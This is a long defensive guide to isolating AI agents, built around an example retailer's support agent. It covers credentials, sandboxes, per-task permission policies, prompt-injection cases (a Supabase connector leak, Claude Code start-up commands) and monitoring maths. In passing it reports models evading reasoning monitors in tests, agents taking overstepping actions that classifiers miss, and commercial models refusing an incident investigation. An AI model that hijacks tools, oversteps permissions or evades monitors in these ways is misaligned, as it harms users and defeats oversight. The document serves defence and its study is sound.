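| Protection | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Secret kept outside the sandbox | Copying the secret and using it elsewhere | Misuse through the program that holds it, or use of an attacker's own key |
| Short-lived token | Use after it expires | Anything the agent or a thief does before then |
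| Token limited to one action | Every other action | Harmful use of the permitted action |

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a session token with fewer permissions, which the user can cancel separately. GitHub puts the key for the language model in one proxy and the credentials for the agent's tools in another. In both designs, the agent can ask for an operation but can't read the secret that authorises it.

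A hijacked agent can still request a harmful operation, and the proxy will add a valid credential to the request. GitHub gives the example of an agent without secrets that overwhelms a project's maintainers with pointless reports. The Cowork theft didn't require the user's credentials because the attacker supplied a key.

Coding agents need many of the programs on their host machine, so GitHub also makes the machine's whole file system readable and then hides selected parts. A secret stored anywhere else would remain readable. Cowork instead gives its virtual machine access only to the folders that the user or the product has chosen. This is safer but would leave a coding agent without many of its tools.

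The value of a short token lifetime depends on how quickly a thief acts. If someone steals a token at a random moment, half its lifetime remains on average, which is 12 hours for a one-day token and 5 minutes for a ten-minute one. A ten-minute key would have expired before the Sysdig intruder used it, but a faster thief could have used one. A short lifetime also does little against an agent that remains hijacked, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens.

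Expiry does protect against human error. Cline tried to cancel its publishing tokens on 9 February but deleted the wrong one, and the registry's management page showed no active tokens. The exposed token worked for eight more days. Rizwan says Cline no longer has long-lived tokens for that registry, and that staff now test cancelled credentials instead of trusting the page.

A token restricted to managing domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent did. Restricting a token is the strongest of the three protections when the job requires only harmless actions, but the company that issues the token has to offer such a restriction, and many don't. The protection is weaker when a permitted action is dangerous. The support agent's token can only read orders, but an attacker could still use it to steal customers' addresses.

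### Two permitted tools that combine into a leak

Suppose the retailer now lets the support agent answer customers directly. The agent can look up orders and send replies, and each tool is fairly harmless on its own. An attacker posing as a customer sends a message containing instructions that lead the agent to look up someone else's order and include that person's address in its reply. The network rules allow this combined use of tools, which is called tool chaining.

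Willison (2025) describes a real design with this weakness, in which a coding assistant had access to a company's database through a connector from the database provider Supabase. A planted support ticket could make the assistant read a private table of access tokens and copy it into the ticket, where the attacker could see it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that researchers demonstrated this on a database with row-level security, which limits the records each user can read. The limits didn't help because the assistant's credential was exempt from them.

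Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. He notes that most such attacks depend on users combining several connectors, but Supabase's connector supplied all three by itself. The retailer therefore can't judge the risk by counting connectors, and needs to check each source the agent reads against each place it can write.

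| Source | Written to | Who can read the result | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Reply | The person who wrote in | Leaks another customer's address and purchases |
| Inbox | Reply | The person who wrote in | Leaks another customer's messages |
| Orders | Draft refund | Staff | Leads staff to approve a false refund |
| Inbox | Draft refund | Staff | Brings an attacker's text into the refund system |

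With r sources and w places to write, there are r × w pairs to check, which here is 2 × 2 = 4. A parcel-tracking tool would add two more because it sends queries to a courier, even if the retailer thought of it as a tool for reading.

The retailer can make the pairs that end in a reply much safer by tying both tools to the ticket, as Anthropic tied Cowork's traffic to the session. When a message arrives, the ticket system issues a token that can only read the sender's orders and send one reply to the sender's address. The model can't choose the customer or the recipient. An attacker who hijacks a session can then get data only from their own orders, instead of from every customer's.

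This works only if each ticket gets a new session. If the agent handles 200 tickets in one session, the earlier ones are still in its input, and an instruction planted in the last ticket could make it repeat details from the other 199. The order token wouldn't prevent that, because the agent has already read those details. The ticket system also has to verify the sender through a customer login, since anyone can forge an email's sender address.

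Some jobs can't be done with such a tie. An agent that looks for fraud has to compare many customers' orders, so the operator might instead remove its ability to write to outsiders, or split the work between separate tools. The tie also doesn't limit what the agent tells the right customer, so a hijacked support agent could still promise an unapproved refund.

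## Defining the isolation boundary for a task

The limits on connections, credentials and tools described so far have to fit together around one task. Some popular agents have no such boundary between tasks. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents that people run on their own machines. One of them, NemoClaw, starts the whole agent in a sandbox, and another, IronClaw, runs many of its tools in one. These sandboxes separate the agent from the machine but not its tasks from one another. All four agents put the results of every tool into the same model input, so text that one tool fetches can change how the agent uses the next. The researchers found no deliberate policy for isolating one tool's work from another's.

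An operator can draw the missing boundary in six steps:

1. List what the task must read, write, contact and remember, and for how long.
2. Mark the inputs that outsiders can write.
3. Split the task wherever outsiders' text, private data and a way to send data out would meet.
4. Choose the unit of isolation: a user, a session, a task or a single tool call.
5. Choose a sandbox strong enough for the code that will run in it.
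6. Set when access expires, what to delete afterwards, and who may grant exceptions.

The operator should settle the first three steps before comparing sandbox products, because a sandbox can't remove access that the agent needs for its task.

### Listing the task's needs and outsiders' inputs

The retailer's list for its support agent is short. It leaves out the direct replies to customers considered earlier, which staff will write themselves.

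| Need | Support agent | For how long | Can outsiders write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | One customer's message and its attachments | A few minutes | Yes |
| Read | The order that the message is about | Seconds | Partly |
| Write | One draft refund | Until staff decide | No |
| Contact | The language model's host and the log collector | While it runs | No |
| Remember | Nothing from one message to the next | – | – |

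An attacker can plant instructions in the order record just by placing an order, because customers type the delivery notes and gift messages in it. This risk is easy to miss because the record belongs to the retailer.

Files that an agent loads when it starts are also easy to overlook. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest one, a developer downloads a stranger's project to review a change. The project's settings file includes a command to run at start-up, and Claude Code used to run it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

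A vague task makes the list harder to write and the agent easier to hijack. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new prompt injections to test defences, and sorts users' requests by how much they leave for the agent to decide. In simulated banking tasks without a defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request was most open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. Each group contained few tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. The order makes sense, though, because an agent asked to do whatever an email says can't easily tell an attacker's instruction from the rest of the email.

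### Where to split the task

Willison's lethal trifecta gives a rule for splitting a task: no single process should combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two is similar but has a broader third condition. As McKerchar summarises it in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself.

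The two rules differ for an agent that can do damage without leaking data. Suppose the support agent could read strangers' messages, see all orders and cancel them, but couldn't send anything out. It would pass the trifecta test because no data can leave, but would rightly fail the Rule of Two because an attacker could make it cancel other customers' orders.

Passing either test doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that reads strangers' messages and pays refunds but can't access private data has only two of the properties, yet an attacker could still use it to steal money. The operator also needs limits on each permitted action, such as a maximum refund.

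Software can enforce the three-way rule before each action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, express it in one line:

block the action if it sends data outside AND depends on outsiders' text AND depends on private data

The FORGE system records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document with planted instructions, then reads an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE blocks the email because both the document and the file could have influenced it. If the agent had read only a public document, the email tool would work normally. In tests, FORGE stopped about as many attacks as stricter information-flow controls, and the agent completed substantially more tasks. But FORGE relies on correct labels, so if an operator marks customers'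 delivery notes as trusted, it won't catch instructions planted in them.

In FORGE, if a message is labelled as depending on an outsider's text, everything based on that message inherits the label. This is why an operator can split a task into separate processes and gain no protection. If the retailer has one process summarise the customer's message and passes the summary to a second process with access to orders, the summary can carry planted instructions. Anthropic warns of a worse case, in which the main agent trusts a helper agent's report more than raw text because the report came from inside the system.

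A form with fixed choices is much safer than a summary. The retailer's first process could fill in an order number, one of up to 10 item lines, one of 4 request types and one of 6 reasons. For any one order, that allows at most 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 different forms. A customer who lies about a parcel can already produce any of them, so an attacker who hijacks the first process gains almost no extra power over the later processes.

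### Choosing the unit of isolation

The unit of isolation is the amount of work that shares one environment, one model input and one set of credentials. When the work is done, the operator discards all three.

| Unit | What remains mixed inside it | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| User | One person's sessions, files and saved memory | A personal assistant that has to remember preferences |
| Session | Every task in one sitting | Coding together with a developer |
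| Task | Every step of one job | Requests from strangers |
| Tool call | Only the data passed to that call | Opening a hostile file or using a powerful credential |

Mixing data from different apps can cause harm even without an attacker. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) gave an assistant two apps, one for doctors' appointments and one for flights. A user mentioned recent heart surgery while booking an appointment. When the user later booked a flight, the assistant passed the medical history to the travel app, which had asked for "personal" information. In the IsolateGPT system, where each app has its own model and memory, the assistant had to ask the user before sharing the data, but a user who refused had to retype their name and travel details.

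Pirch and colleagues recommend isolating each tool call, giving it only the data it needs and a defined way to return its result. They compare this to an ordinary operating system, where one program can't read another's memory. None of the agents they studied works this way, so the case for the benefit still rests more on computer history than on measured results.

For the support agent, a session is too large a boundary because it would mix different customers' tickets. A boundary around each customer is also too large, since the agent doesn't need to remember earlier complaints. The retailer therefore isolates each ticket and separates the three steps within it: reading the message, looking up the order and drafting the refund. For 200 tickets a day, that means 600 starts. Even if each start took two seconds, they would add only 20 minutes of waiting, spread over the day.

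### Choosing the sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they use the kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and network connections. If the agent's code shares a kernel with the host machine, a single flaw in that kernel may let the code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker usually also has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines.

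| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Start-up cost | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and any files the rules leave visible | Almost none | A coding agent on a developer's own machine |
| Container | The kernel, but not the file system | Low, often under a second | Known programs that don't run strangers' code |
| gVisor container | The kernel, but gVisor handles most requests itself and passes on few | Slightly higher, with slower file access | Untrusted code in many short sessions on a server |
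| Small virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor with few simulated devices | Often under a second | Hostile files, with a new machine for each task |
| Full virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor with many simulated devices | Seconds or longer | Desktop work that needs a complete operating system |

The start-up times are approximate and depend on how much software the sandbox has to load. McKerchar cites Copy.Fail as a recent reminder of the limits of isolation on a shared kernel. He also points out that most agent products include some form of sandbox but leave it off by default.

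Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three agent products, largely because their users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is doing. The claude.ai chat product uses a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, so users have nothing to supervise. Anthropic's main concern is protecting those servers, and protecting customers from one another.

Claude Code runs on developers' machines. Because developers can read commands, Anthropic first relied on asking them for permission, but they began approving almost everything. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox in which Claude can read files, write only inside the project folder, and use the network only with permission. Claude Code now asks for permission 84% less often, which is more convenient but improves safety only if developers pay more attention to the remaining requests. Anthropic gives no figure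 for how closely developers review them. Claude can still read files outside the project, so the safety of any passwords in those files depends on the network restriction.

Anthropic also found that experienced developers approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones but interrupt the agent more often. They watch for the agent to go wrong, which works only as long as they can tell when it does.

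Anthropic runs Claude Cowork in a full virtual machine with a fixed boundary because it is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a command that searches for files and deletes them. Users can also choose whether the agent may only read the files in a shared folder, change but not delete them, or change and delete them. A shortcut inside the permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to follow the shortcut before checking whether the real location is allowed.

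At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't show the user what was wrong. Anthropic then moved the program that sends requests to the model out of the virtual machine but kept the code that the agent executes inside it. Anthropic says this reduced security only slightly, because that code still can't get past the machine's file and network limits.

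The support agent is closest to Cowork because staff see only the finished draft and have no chance to interrupt. It also opens files from strangers, so it needs a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement during the run. A small virtual machine is enough because the agent needs software for opening documents but no desktop.

An operator can combine types of isolation. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the company tests agents that attack computer systems, running each in a container inside a disposable virtual machine, with an operating-system sandbox around the agent's process. CrowdStrike says that none of these agents has escaped, but it doesn't say how many tests it ran. It acknowledges that the process sandbox can't withstand a kernel flaw, so it never uses that sandbox alone. The combination makes sense for agents trained to break into systems, but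 it would mostly add work for the retailer's order lookup, which runs no code from outside. Stronger sandboxes can also hide an agent's activity from security software, so the operator has to plan how to monitor the agent.

### Expiry, disposal and exceptions

Each permission should last about as long as the step that needs it. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a sample policy for a bill-paying agent. Permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must check the account balance first. The recipient must also appear in a source the operator trusts, such as the user's own request, so a bank account number found only in an incoming document doesn't qualify.

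Limits on whole runs are cruder but catch cases nobody foresaw. CrowdStrike limits each run's duration, spending and number of tool calls. When an agent reaches a limit, the software refuses the next action, and a person has to approve any increase.

If the operator deletes the environment and the model's input after each task, and the task can't write to any memory or shared data, injected instructions don't outlast the task, even if nobody noticed them. Logs have to be stored elsewhere, where the agent can't alter them. For agents that need memory, McKerchar recommends recording every change to it as a security event.

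Exceptions to the boundary are unavoidable, and an agent must not be able to grant its own. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. Anthropic notes that a persuasive injection or a tired user can get that program to run a command unrestricted. The original version of Cowork had no component that could grant exceptions, so an attacker could not obtain one through persuasion.

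When the job does require exceptions, CrowdStrike's procedure is a good model. The agent pauses, and a named person sees the command and the reason for it. That person can allow it once, allow it for the rest of the run, or refuse and explain why. If no one answers in time, the agent can't run the command. The log records who decided.

Permanent changes need a slower process. McKerchar suggests letting an agent propose a new tool or connection as an edit to the policy file. Automated checks and then a person would review the edit before it takes effect. To limit how many requests people see, he would automate approval of frequent, safe ones and have people review rare, irreversible ones. The retailer could let a support manager approve single cases and require someone from security to approve any change to the policy.

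### Research on limits set for each task

Most research on limits of this kind uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office systems. Attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads, and the benchmark includes 949 combinations of a task and an attack. Researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its real task.

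CaMeL, an influential early design from Google DeepMind, works out the steps of a job from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL makes agents less useful and requires developers to rebuild them. McKerchar found in 2026 that none of the mainstream agent products had adopted it. CaMeL also assumes that the request comes from someone trustworthy, which isn't true when strangers write to a support agent. In that case, the retailer's fixed procedure of reading, looking up and drafting has to replace the trusted request.

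Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, places less burden on developers. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules listing the permitted tool calls, including details such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary software then checks every call against these rules. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. These apply immediately if they only narrow what is permitted, but someone must approve them if they permit anything new. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

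Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, the software approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

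Later systems reach zero successful attacks more often, but some become much less useful. *SPA* (2026) has the model plan first, and with this measure alone, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding strict control over the flow of information stopped those four, but the agent's task completion rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The usual cause was that the system refused to pass text from an untrusted source to a more sensitive tool. Many ordinary tasks, such as reading an invoice and paying it, require that transfer.

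*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a simpler rule, a strict list of approved payees. The list reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. It brought no measurable benefit, since the two models in the test had resisted every attack without it. The test had only 20 combinations of task and attack, and it probably included about five different tasks, since one blocked payment lowered the completion rate by 20 percentage points.

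The oldest of these designs, IsolateGPT, depends more on its users. Out of 1,598 attacks on an assistant without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning. If users approved these requests as readily as Claude Code's users did, about 7% of the attacks would still succeed, though the warnings should reduce approvals. Isolation slowed about three-quarters of queries by less than 30%. The tests used GPT-4, so the attack rates are weak evidence about current models.

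| Source | Limit | Successful attacks, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Separate model and memory for each app | 20.2%, then at most 7.6% | No change |
| Shi and colleagues | Rules written for each request | 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same |
| *SPA* | Control of information flow, added to a fixed plan | 0.4%, then 0% | 53.0%, then 29.0% |
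| *aiAuthZ* | List of approved payees | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 80% |

The rows come from different models and tests, so we can't use them to rank the systems. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares its own system with Progent more fairly. No attack succeeded against either. Under attack, agents completed 58.8% of banking tasks with the paper's system and 59.7% with Progent. For office tasks, the rates were 86.7% and 88.5%. Which reasonable rule system an agent uses seems to matter less than whether it has one.

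A score of zero can also hide harm that the benchmark doesn't count. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent running a Gemma model from 46.5% to 0%. Injected instructions still caused payments to payees the user already knew, which AgentDojo doesn't count as successful attacks even though the account holder would have lost the money. In office tasks, an agent running a Llama model also carried out deletions ordered by attackers in nine combinations.

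*Bounded Agents* examined 18 problem cases and found the same weakness. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, so a rule about types of action couldn't block one without blocking the other. The other four arose because the policy was missing a forbidden combination. Limits for each task are therefore very good at stopping an attacker who needs an unusual action, but weak against one who needs the usual action with different details. The retailer's policy has to specify each of those details: the customer, the payee and the sum.

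Most of the attacks in these tests were also fixed in advance. In *AutoDojo*, a filter that looks for injections stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but 8.2% of newly generated attacks succeeded. A filter is easier to fool than a rule about recipients, but stopping every old attack is weak evidence that either defense will stop new ones.

### The support agent's finished policy

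The retailer can now write the whole boundary on one page. The sums and times are examples.

| | Message reader | Order lookup | Refund drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Turn one message into a form | Return the facts of one order | Draft one refund |
| Uses a language model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads | One message and its attachments | The order number on the form and the customer's identity from the login | The form and the order facts |
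| Writes | Order number, item line, request type and reason | Item, price paid, delivery date and earlier refunds | One draft, up to $100 and never above the price paid |
| Connects to | Model host, through the proxy | Order database, read-only | Model host, through the proxy, and the refund queue |
| Permission | No access to orders or refunds | That customer's orders only | One draft, within 30 seconds, only after a successful lookup |
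| Sandbox | Small virtual machine without a network, for attachments | Container | Container |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Afterwards | Delete the virtual machine and model input | Delete the result | Delete the model input and keep the draft |

All three processes also send logs to a collector that they can't read or edit. The support manager may approve a single refund above $100, which a staff member then enters by hand. Only the security team can change the policy. If neither answers within an hour, the request counts as refused and the ticket goes to staff.

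The order lookup can be an ordinary program, with no language model. It receives an order number, checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and returns four facts. Planted text can't make it do anything else. The program leaves out delivery notes and gift messages, so instructions hidden in them never reach the drafter.

The refund service enforces the $100 limit itself and always refunds the card that paid for the order. This closes the gap that *NOMOS* exposed, in which the agent made an improper payment to an approved payee. A false refund to the right customer is still possible, so staff see the original message next to the draft.

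The order number, which a stranger typed, is the one input the policy accepts that strict control of information flow would reject. The lookup makes this safe enough by comparing the number with the login. An operator can often avoid the loss of usefulness in *SPA* by listing the few outside values that a later step needs and checking each against a source that outsiders can't write to.

A survey of the research can help an operator check a task's boundary definition for gaps. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by which of five boundaries they break first. They suggest that an operator should define, for each boundary, how far to trust what crosses it, what authority it carries, what capabilities it opens and what lasting state it can change.

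| Boundary | What crosses it here | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | The customer's message | Can change only the values on the form |
| Outside content and agent | An attachment | Opens only in a virtual machine without a network |
| Agent and agent | The reader's form | Four fields, three of them with fixed choices |
| Agent and tool | The order facts | Four fields, none written by customers |
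| Agent and action | The draft refund | Limited sum, fixed card, approval by staff |

Jing and colleagues point out that serious failures often cross several boundaries, while many benchmarks test only one. If a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet caused a false refund to reach staff, Jing and colleagues would class it as a failure at the boundary between outside content and the agent, even though the damage appeared three steps later. An operator who only tightened the refund rules would not fix the original weakness.

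### Boundaries that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose the retailer had instead used one agent in an all-day session, with access to the inbox and every order, and permission to send replies and issue refunds of up to $1,000. This boundary is **too wide**, but wide boundaries rarely cause complaints, and the agent would have worked smoothly until an attack. The signs are in the policy and the logs. One process combines all three parts of the trifecta. The agent has permissions that it hasn't used for weeks, and nobody remembers why it has them. If a tester asks for another customer's order, the request succeeds.

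A boundary that is **too narrow** becomes obvious much sooner. Suppose the lookup accepted only orders from the last 30 days, the form didn't list late delivery as a reason, and the limit was $20. The software would reject ordinary requests, the support manager would approve the same exception every day, and staff would start doing the work by hand. The worst sign is a workaround, such as staff abandoning the agent and pasting customers' messages into another one with wider access.

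The refund limit is an example of how to choose a setting between the two. Suppose customers ask for 60 refunds a day, and the refund service accepts at most 20 drafts an hour, the limit proposed earlier.

| Limit per refund | Requests within the limit | Possible loss in an hour if staff approve everything |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 30 of 60 | $400 |
| $100 | 54 of 60 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | 59 of 60 | $20,000 |

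Raising the limit from $20 to $100 lets the agent handle 24 more requests a day but puts an extra $1,600 at risk each hour. Raising it again to $1,000 adds only five requests a day and puts another $18,000 at risk each hour. Staff can easily handle the six daily requests above $100 themselves.

Software can find some of these mistakes before an agent starts work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analyser reads a policy and reports whether an agent could hold access to sensitive data and a way to send it out at the same time. It also checks whether the agent can obtain all the permissions each legitimate job needs. In their own banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could receive because two rules contradicted each other. It can't check whether $100 is the right limit, or whether an operator has wrongly marked a source as trusted.

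When a boundary is too narrow, the operator should widen only the part that caused the refusals. For example, if customers often forget their order number, the retailer could let them log in and pick the order from a list. The message reader would still have no access to orders.

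## Detection and automatic shutdown inside the boundary

A hijacked support agent can do little inside its boundary, but it can still draft a false refund for the customer who wrote in, and an attacker who opens many tickets can get many such drafts. A flaw in the sandbox or a mistake in a rule could also let the agent act outside the boundary. The retailer needs monitoring to notice these problems in time and records to find out afterwards what the agent did.

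### Harm within permitted access

A false refund looks much like a real one in a single ticket, so comparing tickets is more useful. Suppose the retailer's 60 refund requests a day arrive at random over ten hours, an average of six an hour, and an attacker adds three false ones an hour. The Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events fall within a fixed period, gives the odds that an alarm that counts requests will go off.

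| Alarm threshold | False alarms without an attack | Chance of catching the attacker on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 requests in an hour | One about every 5 days | 89% |
| 15 requests in an hour | One about every 70 days | 35% |

A missed day could cost $3,000 if staff approved every false draft at the $100 limit, so the lower threshold is probably worth the extra false alarms. Real requests come in bursts, for example after a courier loses a delivery, so the retailer should expect more false alarms than the table shows.

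Records of what an agent did are useful only if someone can read them quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs of the July 2026 intrusion with commercial models. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's request full of attack commands from an attacker's, so the models refused the work. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before they need it.

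### How many alarms are false

Suppose a larger retailer handles 10,000 tickets a day, each in a separate run of the agent, and one run in 100,000 is compromised. Its monitor detects 90% of compromised runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

false alarms = 10,000 × 0.01 = about 100 a day

true alarms = 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.09 a day, or one every 11 days

Reviewing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. Staff would see about 1,100 false alarms for every true one, and would surely start dismissing alarms without reading them closely.

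If p is the share of runs that are compromised, r the share of those that the monitor detects and f the share of legitimate runs that it flags, then

share of alarms that are true = p·r ÷ (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Because p is so small, f matters far more than r. Even if r were 100%, there would be 1,000 false alarms for every true one.

A narrow boundary makes a much lower f possible. The order lookup needs to contact only the order database and the log collector, so an attempt to connect elsewhere is suspicious in itself. On a flat network, the same attempt might be a new way of doing the job. If only 0.01% of legitimate runs try to connect outside the boundary, the larger retailer gets one false alarm a day, and about one alarm in 12 is real.

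This assumes that 90% of hijacked runs try to leave. If half of them stay within their permitted access, only about one alarm in 21 is true, and the alarm misses those attacks. The retailer therefore still needs the refund counter.

Another way to lower f is to check suspicious runs more than once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring. The first uses activation probes, which are classifiers that examine a model's internal activity and take little compute. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, so they also raise many false alarms. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history. For sensitive work, OpenAI adds a layer that compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person.

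If a second check dismissed 99% of the larger retailer's 100 false alarms a day and kept all the true alarms, one false alarm a day would remain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both checks rely on much the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. The checks also use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

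A first layer that uses little compute may also miss a whole type of attack. To look for such gaps, OpenAI sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the probes never caught a certain attack, it would have to happen 14 times before the sample had an even chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%). That rate is acceptable for finding common problems but not for stopping a rare, serious one. OpenAI sends all activity from its most advanced models' training runs and all its internal coding traffic straight to the second layer.

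### How well people and software supervise agents

Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% isn't an error rate, but approval is weak evidence that an action is safe when the user isn't paying attention.

Anthropic found that the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of overstepping actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If one action in 1,000 oversteps, 100,000 actions would include 100 that overstep. The classifier would block about 83 of those and about 400 harmless ones. Roughly one block in six would be justified, which is good for an alarm of this kind, but about 17 overstepping actions would still go through.

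The effect of the classifier's 17% miss rate depends on the attack. If the classifier judges each overstep independently, an attack that needs three oversteps to get through succeeds 0.5% of the time (0.17³), while one that can try ten and needs only one to get through succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox, and the second calculation supports that view.

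Newer measurements are encouraging but less precise. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a similar mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI ran this reviewer on recorded sessions from the Hugging Face intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and they cover only sessions already known to be dangerous, so they don't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

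OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts that needed human review, according to LLMBase. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves, along with others that they hadn't. But employees only report what they notice, so the monitor could still have missed the hardest cases, which neither people nor software notice. It reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, which is useful for finding patterns but too late to stop the agent.

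Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning may become less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade such monitors in tests, mostly when researchers told them to try. Records of an agent's actions, such as connections and file changes, don't depend on the model describing its plans honestly.

### Which stops to automate

After the intrusion, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Software can stop an agent that quickly, but it will sometimes stop the wrong one, so the operator has to compare the harm that automatic shutdown prevents with the harm its mistakes cause.

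Suppose a wrongly stopped ticket costs the larger retailer $5, because a staff member has to handle it, and stopping a hijacked run saves the full $100 refund. With one true alarm every 11 days, automatic stops save about $9 a day. If only attempts to leave the boundary trigger a stop, the one false alarm a day costs $5, leaving a net saving of about $4. If the general monitor also triggers stops, its 100 false alarms cost $500 a day, so its alarms need a second check before they stop a run.

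Now suppose the alarm takes the shared order server offline for an hour, which costs $20,000 in lost sales. When one alarm in 12 is true, the server goes offline 12 times for each real attack, so this response pays only if an attack would cost more than $240,000. An attack might cost that much if someone is copying the entire order database, but most alarms don't involve a loss that large, so a person needs to judge whether a given alarm does.

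Attackers can also exploit automatic stops by deliberately sending text that sets off the alarm. If each ticket runs separately, a customer who does this can delay only their own ticket. But if the alarm took the order server offline, anyone able to send a message could close the shop.

A faulty monitor could do similar damage by stopping every ticket at once. The retailer can limit this by letting the software stop at most, say, 50 runs an hour and having it page a person when it reaches that limit. Until that person responds, new tickets should go to staff, because if the agent kept handling them, an attacker could use up the 50 stops and then work undisturbed.

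### Designing the response

Every alarm needs an answer to four questions before it first goes off. The retailer's plan might look like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | What stops | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run repeatedly tries to connect outside its list | Software | The run and its token | The run stays stopped, and staff handle the ticket |
| More than 12 refund requests in an hour | Software first, then the support manager | New drafts from the agent | Drafts stay blocked, and staff write refunds by hand |
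| Code has escaped from a virtual machine | Software first, then the security team | All network paths from the agents' machines | The paths stay closed |
| Someone may control the order server | The security team | The server, if necessary | After 15 minutes, software cuts the agents' connection but leaves the shop open |

In the last row, the software takes a less disruptive step itself and leaves the decision to close the shop to a person. That step still reduces the harm if nobody answers the page.

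The retailer should both end the agent's run and cancel its token. Ending the run stops the process, but a thief who has copied the token can keep using it from another machine. Cancelling the token alone leaves the hijacked process running, perhaps with other credentials it has found. The retailer also has to check that each service rejects a cancelled token immediately, because some services accept any correctly signed token until it expires. Closing the network path is a good extra step when nobody knows which processes or tokens are involved.

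The automatic shutdown must not destroy the evidence. The boundary's normal rule is to delete the virtual machine and the model's input after each ticket. When an alarm goes off, the software should instead freeze the machine, cut its connections and save a copy for the investigators.

OpenAI now offers automatic stopping to companies that build agents on its models, but it leaves much of the work to them. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. It can block further requests in a conversation only if the application uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognise the conversation's next request. For other requests through the same interface, the system sends alerts but doesn't stop the agent. It doesn't cover requests through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface.

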